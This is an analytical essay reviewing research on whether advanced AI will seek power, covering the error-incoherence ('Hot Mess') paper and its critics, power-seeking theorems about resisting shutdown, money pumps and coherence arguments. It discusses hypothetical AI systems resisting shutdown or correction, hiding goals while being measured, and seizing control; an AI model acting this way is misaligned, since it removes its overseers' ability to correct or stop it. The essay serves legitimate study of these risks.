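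Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding is that when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance, meaning that their mistakes were more likely to differ from one attempt to the next. They take this as evidence that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look less like the pursuit of a wrong goal and more like industrial accidents. Their web summary gives the example of a model that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

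### Difficulty and length

Models reason for longer about hard questions, so the trend might reflect difficulty rather than length. Even so, more mistakes don't necessarily mean a larger share of variance, because a difficult question can mislead a model into the same wrong answer every time, which would add to bias. The result is therefore less obvious than it seemed to a commenter on a critical post about the paper, who reasoned that everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks.

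Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. For each question, they divided a model's attempts into those longer and those shorter than that model's median length. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts varied more.

Even this comparison has another possible explanation. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can reach any of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if the models were no more likely to drift from the task.

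There is also some evidence against the idea that longer reasoning causes errors to vary. When the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause, just as a driver who is lost takes longer to arrive.

### Mixed results on model size

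Hägele and colleagues did not find that larger models were steadily more consistent, a pattern that might have meant the variation was a temporary weakness. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

A model can have lower bias and lower variance than another and still have a higher error-incoherence. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 50 and a variance of 50, and a larger one has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 20. The total error falls from 100 to 30, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 67%.

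Something like this happened in an artificial experiment in which researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM (2026) disputes this interpretation in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong. RobertM argues that the smaller networks were biased because they lacked ability, and that nothing suggests they were aiming at a different target. Their bias is therefore little evidence of how a powerful system with the wrong goal would behave. RobertM also says that the paper's abstract emphasises the cases in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency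 stayed the same or improved with size. For example, the Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions and slightly less so on the hardest.

The paper also reports a survey in which separate groups of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. A commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that by this kind of judgement a thermostat is more coherent than Google. Google has many projects that don't all serve one purpose, but it can still pursue each effectively.

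### What inconsistent errors can tell us

RobertM makes a more basic objection to using a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would be almost perfectly accurate, but it would count as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error would be variance. Similarly, the third model in the table is never more than a minute out, but it gets the same 100% as the one that is always ten minutes out. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything gets 0%. The ratio measures what share of a model's error is variance, not how much error there is or how well the model pursues a goal.

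One of the researchers replied under the post, agreed with some of the criticisms and said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The researcher described the team's measure more precisely as "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same error when it repeats a task. The team had not studied how few errors models make, or whether errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", but still concludes that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that serve no stable goal.

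Another commenter defended the link to goals, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it and would choose that way each time. Its failures should therefore be consistent, so varied failures are some evidence that the system has no such goal. RobertM answered that a system hiding its goal would behave well while researchers were measuring it. Its remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes, which could be as random as those of a harmless system. The defender's argument applies best to systems that don't know they are being measured or have no reason to hide anything.

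Varied behaviour can also be the best way to pursue a goal. Someone playing rock, paper, scissors against a good opponent should choose at random, and a novelist may want a different suggestion each time she asks. This objection applies less to the experiments, because most of the tasks had a correct answer, but it limits what we can conclude about tasks without one.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They describe language models as systems that move through a huge space of possible states, and say that only a tiny fraction of such systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replies, with an argument he credits to Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and companies deliberately train models to complete long tasks.

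Consistent errors can also arise when developers train a model to pursue the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues think their tasks had well-specified targets, so their experiments provide little evidence about such errors. They expect these errors to become relatively more important as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what its training rewarded.

The most important gap for deciding whether a system optimises is consistency within a single attempt. Suppose a person asks a travel assistant for the hotel nearest to her meeting. In half of its attempts the assistant looks for the cheapest hotel, and in the other half for the most luxurious. Comparing the attempts would show high variance and no common objective. Yet in each attempt the assistant might compare dozens of hotels, switch to another when its first choice is full and continue until it has booked one. The commenter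 who defended the paper doubted that such a system would be stable, because whatever changed its goal between attempts could also change it halfway through a long task.

One could check by making a luxury hotel unavailable after the assistant has settled on it. If the assistant has a goal for that attempt, it should find another luxury hotel, even if it would have looked for a cheap one had it started again.

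## Judging whether power-seeking follows

A travel assistant looking for a luxury hotel needs a booking site and a working credit card. An assistant looking for the cheapest hotel needs them too, and neither will book anything if its owner switches it off mid-search. So even if we don't know which kind of hotel an assistant is looking for, we can guess some of what it has reason to keep. Instrumental convergence is the more general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means.

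### The informal argument

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates. Survival is the most obvious, because an agent that no longer exists can't make paperclips or fetch coffee. Resources, information and better reasoning help with almost any task. An agent also has reason to protect its final goal, since a machine that wants more paperclips will probably get fewer if someone changes it to want fewer. Tarsney thinks many, if not all, of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

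Turning this into a warning about AI requires further premises. One is that making a system intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals. Another is that developers can't easily be confident they have removed an unwanted tendency from a system before they release it. A third is that a system with superhuman abilities would be dangerous if it valued power. Even if all three are true, the warning fails if most goals give an agent no reason to seek power.

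### A theorem about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned part of the argument into a theorem. Its agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, sees which state it is in, and knows the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy for that function. Turner and colleagues then ask what optimal policies have in common across reward functions.

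Suppose a machine has to press one of two buttons. "Off" turns it off for good, and "On" lets it choose to work in a warehouse, a workshop or a garden. We assign the utilities 10, 5, 3 and 1 to these four outcomes in some order. There are 24 possible orders, or permutations, and a machine that maximises utility presses whichever button leads to the outcome with utility 10.

| Utility of "off" | Permutations | Best outcome behind "on" | Gain from pressing "on" |
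|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | −5 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

In 18 of the 24 permutations, the machine has to stay on to reach the best outcome. This is true whatever the exact utilities are, as long as one is higher than the rest. Whenever the machine prefers "off", we can swap the utility of "off" with that of the warehouse, the workshop or the garden, and each swap gives a permutation in which it prefers "on".

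The theorem compares two choices that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose we can relabel the outcomes so that each one in the second set has its own counterpart in the first. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown typically leads to one permanent state while staying on leads to several, so most permutations favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions make it best for the player to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can't reach any other outcome. This holds even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

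This result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to keep its options open. If we assign rewards at random, the moment after pressing "on" is equally likely to be better or worse than "off".

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over the possible reward functions

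where R(s) is the reward in that state, V(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for merely being there, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. "Off" then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Once the machine has pressed "on" it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

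It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power in this sense, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. We can build a similar one from three towns where the commuter might settle, each equally likely to suit her best. One road takes her to town A, where she can stay or drive on to a fork that leads to B and C. Another road goes straight to the fork. Town A gives her more power than the fork (3/4 against 2/3), because she can reach all three towns from A but only B and C from the fork. But if B or C suits her best, which happens two times in three, going through A is a detour and she should drive straight to the fork.

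The theorem's assumptions are strong. Most real tasks involve hidden information, trained systems are rarely optimal, and irregular chance events can prevent one set of outcomes from containing an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner (2022) went further in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, where he suggested that since most agents' goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

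### Retargetable ways of choosing

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. The paper considers any process that selects behaviour and has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The process is retargetable from "off" to "on" if some permutation turns every setting that favours "off" into one that favours "on". If n permutations do this, and no two produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour "on" as favour "off". In the example, three swaps meet these conditions, and 18 settings favour "on" while 6 favour "off".

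A satisficing machine can meet this condition too. Suppose it picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5. In 12 of the permutations "off" is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the machine presses "on" half the time. In the other 12, both acceptable outcomes are behind "on". Its average chance of pressing "on" is therefore

(12 × 1/2 + 12 × 1) ÷ 24 = 3/4

which is the same as for the maximiser. The table compares several other ways of choosing.

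| How the machine chooses | Average chance of pressing "on" |
|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 75% |
| Takes the worst outcome | 75% |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 75% |
| Picks one of the four outcomes at random | 75% |
| Tosses a coin to choose a button | 50% |
| Considers "off" first and accepts it if it is worth at least 3 | 25% |
| Always presses "off" | 0% |
| Always presses "on" | 100% |

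The machine that considers "off" first is satisficing, like the commuter who took the first acceptable flat she viewed. It presses "off" in 18 of the 24 permutations, which reverses the tendency. Satisficing therefore leads to the same result as maximising only if the machine treats outcomes alike apart from their utility.

The last two machines press the same button whatever the utilities are, so their behaviour doesn't depend on goals. Turner and Tadepalli give an agent that always makes the fatal choice as an example of a non-retargetable agent. But a machine that picks an outcome at random also ignores its utilities, and it still meets the formal condition for retargetability because "on" is always more likely. The condition is therefore broader than the ordinary idea of giving an agent a new goal.

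The setting doesn't have to be a goal either. One of Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man players reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It survives under five of the six settings without valuing survival or anything survival makes possible.

### Habits shaped by reward

Someone with a strict habit resembles the machine that always presses the same button, because she acts the same way even when the result loses its value. But reward may have determined which habit she acquired. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Their result could therefore apply to a habit because of how it was trained, even though the finished habit does not respond to goals.

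Suppose an engineer trains the machine by giving it 10, 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on which of four outcomes it reaches, until it presses one button without comparing anything. If the training always finds the button that leads to the most points, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the points produce a habit of pressing "on". This result holds only if the training meets several conditions.

During training, the machine must find the outcomes that "on" leads to. If it finds only the warehouse, the training compares "off" with one other outcome, and "on" wins in 12 cases out of 24. If it finds two of the three, "on" wins in 16. Turner and colleagues describe an extreme case with two places. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. The second leads to three, but two of those require the agent to pick exactly the right action from an astronomically large number. An agent that knew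 everything would have more power in the second place, but one that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it can do more from the first.

For power-seeking to follow, changing the rewards must also change the habit. If the machine happens to press "on" in its first few attempts and never tries "off" after that, it will end up with the same habit however the engineer assigns the points. The same is true if the engineer trains it to copy an operator who always presses "off", because that training doesn't use the points.

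Finally, the 24 assignments must be about equally likely. An engineer who wants a machine that people can switch off will not choose the points at random.

Even when all this holds, the result is a habit of staying on in familiar circumstances. If someone rewires the machine so that the "on" button turns it off, a machine acting from habit presses the button anyway, much as an extensively trained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A machine that plans, and knows about the wiring, would press the other button. If someone removed both buttons, it might look for another way to stay on. So training on rewards can produce behaviour that keeps options open without producing an agent that would find new ways to do so.

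Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow as training methods improve. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for AI systems because its rewards are rare. If a weak method never reaches the distant parts of the game, moving the reward from one distant room to another won't change what the system does. They argue that stronger methods are more retargetable, and speculate that advanced training may eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. That depends on how trained systems generalise because, as they note, a system that learns from a reward doesn't necessarily end up trying to get it.

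### Agents without goals

The informal argument for instrumental convergence does not apply to a person or AI system without goals. Omohundro and Bostrom infer that agents will pursue certain things from the fact that those things are useful, which assumes that the agents do things because they are useful. The blue-minimising robot does nothing to stop anyone fitting a colour-inverting lens over its camera, although an agent that wanted to destroy blue objects would have good reason to prevent this.

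Pointing out that every agent has a trivial utility function doesn't restore the argument either. That function rewards the agent for its actions and ignores their outcomes. If it gives 1 to pressing "off" and 0 to pressing "on", its only other permutation gives 1 to "on" and 0 to "off", so the tendency towards "on" disappears.

A system can hold on to power without having goals. A machine with a habit of pressing "on" stays on in familiar surroundings just as reliably as one that does so in order to work in the garden. A system may also pursue different goals on different attempts but need the same means each time. A travel assistant that looks for luxury hotels on half its attempts and cheap ones on the other half needs the credit card on all of them. Errors that vary from one attempt to the next are therefore weak evidence that a system won't consistently pursue the same means.

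A system can also fall in between, ranking outcomes consistently but doing little to bring them about. The language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment had very predictable preferences, but they wrote no better when the prompt promised an outcome they preferred. A ranking like this gives us little reason to expect a model to acquire resources to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

### Which goals are likely

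The figure of 18 in 24 gives each permutation equal weight, but designers don't choose goals at random. Suppose engineers want a machine that accepts shutdown. They make "off" its best outcome 80% of the time, and otherwise give it one of the 24 permutations at random. The machine then presses "on" with a probability of 0.2 × 3/4, or 15%. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems which assume so little about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement. He compares the count to a choice between helping an old lady and insulting, mugging or murdering her. Most permutations of the true moral values would rank another option above helping her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

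Turner and colleagues noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, and a 15% chance of resisting shutdown could still be far too high. But a figure like the 80% in the example has to come from evidence about how well designers succeed, and the theorem doesn't provide any.

The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If "off" leads to five different dreams and "on" still leads to three places, "off" leads to the best of the eight outcomes in five eighths of permutations. By the original reasoning, most agents would choose to dream, and designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If a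 sophisticated agent would instead treat all the dreams as much the same, we need to know how it values outcomes, not just how many there are.

One could answer that most goals worth giving to a machine concern the outside world, and that all the dreams affect that world in the same way. Dreamland would then count as roughly one outcome, and most such goals would still favour "on". This is a reasonable defence of the shutdown result, but it assumes that machines will have goals of this kind.

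Turner later argued that every claim about convergence relies on assumptions about how the agent selects its plans, which he calls its psychology. Some writers on AI risk say instead that convergence is a fact about the set of possible plans, whatever the agent is like. They imagine picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, and expect that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Turner replies that this is a claim about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals, and that both depend on the agent's psychology.

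Suppose the most effective plan is dangerous and works 90% of the time, while the best safe plan works 70% of the time. That difference of 20 percentage points is a fact about the world, and agents facing it can differ in whether they give up those points to be safe.

A critic of Turner's argument compared the set of plans to gas in two connected containers. Someone who closes the door between the containers will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A person could in principle operate the door cleverly enough to do it, but the number of arrangements still explains why people fail. The number of dangerous plans might explain AI disasters in the same way, but only if AI systems select plans with about as little regard for safety as someone closing a door has for individual particles. Developers try to train systems to prefer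 safe plans, so showing that systems select plans this way requires evidence about the systems themselves.

### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know only that it maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends what it can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival often fits this description, since an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it.

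Real options are seldom so easy to compare, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict choices in this way. We can illustrate the two kinds of power in his proof with four outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives two agents' expected utilities from a veto, a boost and absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain.

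| Agent | Veto | Boost | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first agent wants the veto and the second wants the boost. Permuting the utilities doesn't change either preference, so we can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent we are dealing with. In cases like this, we can't infer what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful.

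Absolute power is at least as good as anything else for both agents. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power, and where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

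The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about designers, the only things a wide range of agents will tend to pursue are keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that taking power away from humans might not preserve an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that tends not to close off its options need not try to make them as secure as possible.

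The tendency to keep options open can be very weak. If one button leads to 51 outcomes and another to 49, the best outcome is behind the first in 51% of permutations. Shutdown is unusual because it closes off nearly every option at once. A weak tendency isn't always reassuring, though. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But the 51% in the example is the chance of pressing a button that leads to slightly more outcomes, which is very different from taking control of anything.

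### Useful power and dominance

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of convergence often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue them. The third is that agents will pursue them to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Using himself as an example, he says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

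The machine with two buttons shows that the third claim doesn't follow from the others. If there is no penalty for pressing "on", the machine does so in 18 of the 24 permutations. Now suppose that pressing "on" requires harming someone, and that this lowers the value of the outcome by 6 units. The best outcome it can get from "on" is then worth 4, which is better than "off" in only 12 permutations. If the harm lowers the value by 8 units, "on" is better in only 6.

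Risk has a similar effect on agents that have no moral concerns. Suppose an agent would get 10 if it seized control and 1 if it tried and failed. If it can have 5 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above 4/9. If it can have 9 without trying, it needs a chance above 8/9. An agent that does well without seizing control therefore has much less reason to risk the attempt, though it may still try when the odds are good enough.

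The theorem about shutdown supports the third claim only indirectly. It is a reason to think that a machine already trying to dominate people would resist being stopped. But a machine with no such aim can also resist shutdown, for example to finish weeding a garden. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad is right that this goes beyond what they proved.

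Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but lacking the moral understanding or motivation that might restrain them. Existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, but an agent can understand that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, so this objection leaves the matter open. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider it no more likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it, so on balance the tendency to seek power might remain. Once we have evidence about a particular system's values, we no longer have to treat the two as equally likely.

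A person can gain power without taking it from someone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

The travel assistant has reason to keep the credit card it needs, but that one card is enough to pay for the hotel. To predict that it would take over its owner's bank account, we would need reason to think that the extra money would help with the booking, that the assistant could find a way to take it, and that nothing else it values counts against taking it.

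## Judging whether a system will come to optimise more

A travel assistant that now follows a few booking rules may work quite differently after its developers retrain it. If it then compares a wider range of outcomes more consistently, the argument for instrumental convergence will apply to it better. According to a long-standing argument, capable agents will change in this way, because an agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function does badly by its own standards.

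### Money pumps

Suppose the assistant has booked a room at the Albion hotel. It prefers the Bristol to the Albion, the Crown to the Bristol and the Albion to the Crown, and in each case it would pay more than £1 to get the room it prefers. A dealer who knows this offers it three swaps at £1 each.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Albion | Bristol | £1 |
| 2 | Bristol | Crown | £2 |
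| 3 | Crown | Albion | £3 |

The assistant has its original room back but is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This is called a money pump. It doesn't work on an agent that maximises a fixed utility function over rooms and money. Such an agent pays for a swap only if its utility goes up, and three increases in a row can't leave it with the same room and less money.

The assistant could protect itself without making its preferences consistent. It could refuse to pay for any room it has already given up, which would end the trading after two swaps. Or it could look ahead and see that taking the second swap would leave it with the Albion and £3 poorer, because once it held the Crown it would accept the third. If refusing the second swap ends the trading, it would keep the Bristol and be only £1 poorer, which it prefers. It would therefore stop after the first swap.

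In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works even on agents that look ahead. In a simple version, the dealer calls three times and always offers the next room in the circle for £1, whatever the assistant said before. The assistant will accept on the third call, whichever room it has. On the second call, accepting will therefore move it two rooms round the circle, and refusing will move it only one. It would pay £1 for the further room, so it will accept then too. On the first call, accepting leads back to the Albion for a total of £3, while refusing leads to the Crown for £2. The assistant would pay £1 to have the Albion instead of the Crown, so it accepts and knowingly loses £3.

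The assistant can still escape if it can make a plan and stick to it, such as taking the Bristol and then refusing every offer. The dealer also has to know the assistant's preferences and be able to make repeated offers. Where nobody is trying to exploit an agent, circular preferences may do it very little harm.

### Incomplete preferences

An agent can also fail to fit a utility function because it has no preference between some options. Suppose the assistant books rooms for two colleagues. Ana cares only about the price and Ben only about the walk to the meeting. The assistant prefers one room to another only if it is better for one colleague and no worse for the other. It then has no preference between a distant room at £80 and a nearby one at £120. It isn't indifferent either, since taking £1 off the price of one room wouldn't make the assistant prefer that room.

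A dealer might try to exploit this by swapping the £80 room for the nearby one, then swapping that for the distant room again at £85. Neither swap goes against the assistant's preferences, but the assistant ends up paying £5 more for the same room. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that agents can avoid such losses by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. The assistant gave up the distant room at £80, so under this rule it would refuse the same room at £85.

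In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Ana would veto the first swap because the nearby room costs more, so the dealer would fail.

Vetoes can still block changes that would together benefit everyone. Suppose a different room on Monday would save £50 but add 5 minutes to the walk, and a different room on Tuesday would cost £5 more but save 30 minutes. Ben vetoes the first change and Ana the second, although the two together would save £45 and 25 minutes. Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that subagents have reason to agree in advance to accept such combinations. A committee that makes enough of these agreements may end up exchanging minutes for pounds at a steady rate, as an agent with a single utility function would. So a system with incomplete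 preferences can be safe from exploitation and still have some reason to make them complete, provided its subagents can make agreements and keep them.

### Grace's force towards goal-directedness

Losing money doesn't automatically make an agent more coherent. In a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace treats such losses as incentives to change. An agent may correct its own preferences, its makers may correct them, or competition may favour agents that waste less. She gives the example of someone who refuses to buy a red ball for $13, but whose AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Even if the purchase fits the AI's own preferences, its owner has a reason to change the AI.

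Grace accepts Shah's point that some utility function fits any behaviour, but she denies that this removes the incentive to change. Whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants as well as what it does. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, an assistant that would rather keep its £3 has a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that makes its trades look sensible.

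She claims that becoming more coherent could make some kinds of behaviour more likely, though it doesn't rule any out. She guesses that it favours behaviour most people would recognise as goal-directed. But she says this force isn't enough by itself to show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong it is.

It hasn't been strong enough to make people coherent. Grace mentions the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so these preferences violate the independence axiom. Grace doesn't think we can infer from this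 how fast AI systems will change, since computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution hundreds of thousands of years.

### How far the force might go

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that a force towards goal-directedness could stop well before a system becomes dangerously goal-directed. How quickly a particular system would become more coherent, and how coherent it would have to be to cause a disaster, are empirical questions. Without answers to both, we can't infer from the force's existence whether to expect a disaster within any given time.

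She describes a range of systems that push towards an outcome without maximising a utility function. A simple thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the other end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. People are somewhere in between.

A system near the thermostat end of the spectrum could still be very useful. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It reliably tidies the house in the conditions its designers planned for, but it doesn't look for new ways to do so. Unless some of its rules lead it to modify itself, it is under no internal pressure to become more coherent.

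Attempts at self-correction can also fail. In another of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equally good, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, while treating bananas as at least as good as pears, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than successful repairs, but she doesn't know.

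Commercial incentives also favour more optimisation in some ways and less in others. A customer wants an assistant that finds another hotel when the first is full, because otherwise she has to do the planning herself, but she doesn't want it to take out a loan in her name to pay for a better one. If a system that maximises a slightly wrong utility function tends to do things like that, customers will prefer one that optimises less. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She calls this minor evidence and expects the market to favour somewhat more goal-directedness than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

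### Fixed goals and goal-models

An agent could become more coherent without coming to pursue a single goal in everything it does. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses the term "wrapper-mind" for an agent with a fixed goal outside all its other thinking. The goal determines how the agent uses its abilities, and nothing the agent learns can change it. nostalgebraist sees no good reason to assume that advanced AI will have this structure, especially as humans don't. A chess player may try very hard to win all afternoon and not care about chess at dinner. Someone may work for years to become a lawyer, then think about her life and decide that she no longer wants to be one. Both people use their intelligence to help choose their goals as well as the means to them.

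One reply is that an agent with a fixed goal has reason to protect it, so a wrapper-mind would tend to remain one. That explains why a wrapper-mind might last, but not why training would produce one. An agent with several motives can also become more consistent by preventing them from conflicting. A parent who cares about both her job and her children might stop arranging meetings at bedtime, without working out how much work she would trade for time with them.

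Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes in *On Goal-Models* (2026) that we describe intelligent agents' goals as goal-models instead of utility functions. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they score almost any possible world on fairly simple features, and goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have an idea of a great cathedral that includes how every part fits with the others, yet not know how to score two flawed cathedrals, or whether to prefer a 60% chance of one to an 80% chance of the other.

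Ngo compares pursuing such an ideal to steering a rocket by repeatedly checking and correcting its course, without working out how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This works less well for distant goals. A chief executive can steer a company, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive has to choose between plans first. Ngo suggests that people make such choices partly to preserve an identity, such as being a good person or a successful one, so even choosing a plan may be a kind of steering.

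A commenter on the essay gives the decision transformer as an existing example of an agent without a utility function. It learns from recordings, for instance of Atari games, to predict what players do. To make it play, someone asks for the moves of a player who goes on to win, and the system carries out the moves it predicts. According to the commenter, it plays decently but doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win.

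Ngo calls his idea inchoate, since he doesn't know exactly what a model of the world is either. It's also unclear how the idea would change predictions about power. Ngo's great architects refuse to compromise, and someone like that might go to great lengths to get money and land. But if a goal-model guides an agent only in situations close to its ideal, the agent may not take every opportunity to advance the goal in other situations. Even an uncompromising architect has to choose between a taller tower and better glass when her budget is limited. If her choices fit a stable trade-off across many projects, a utility function will describe them well after all.

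### Why most people don't seize power

People are intelligent, have goals and can notice contradictions in what they want, but most don't seem to gather as much power as they could. This is reassuring about AI only if it happens for reasons that would also apply to AI.

Suppose a management job opens at the commuter's firm, and whoever gets it will help decide where the office goes. She doesn't apply. Perhaps she is a weak optimiser who would love a shorter drive but hasn't thought of the job as a way to get one. Perhaps she lacks the ability and expects to lose to a stronger candidate. Or perhaps she could win by spreading rumours about her rivals, but holds back because her colleagues would find out and shun her.

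Each explanation could produce the same number of people applying for promotion or standing for office, so we can't use that number to work out which is right. We would learn more by removing the obstacles one at a time. A friend could point out to her that the manager helps to choose the office, and then the firm could offer her the job without a contest. If she still says no, she may value her free evenings more than the job, in which case turning it down was good optimising.

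All three explanations are probably true of some people. Weak optimising fits the evidence on habits and on how badly people pursue even the goals they talk about, but it doesn't explain why people who plan their careers carefully usually stay within the law. Grace says that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She expects incentives like these to keep fewer kinds of values in check when the agent is more capable.

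None of the three would necessarily restrain an advanced AI system. Training could make it better at noticing useful means and carrying them out, and the consequences would deter it less if it could avoid detection. But if the commuter turns the job down because she cares about her evenings, greater capability wouldn't change that. The same would be true of an AI system with values that count against taking power, if developers could reliably give it those values.

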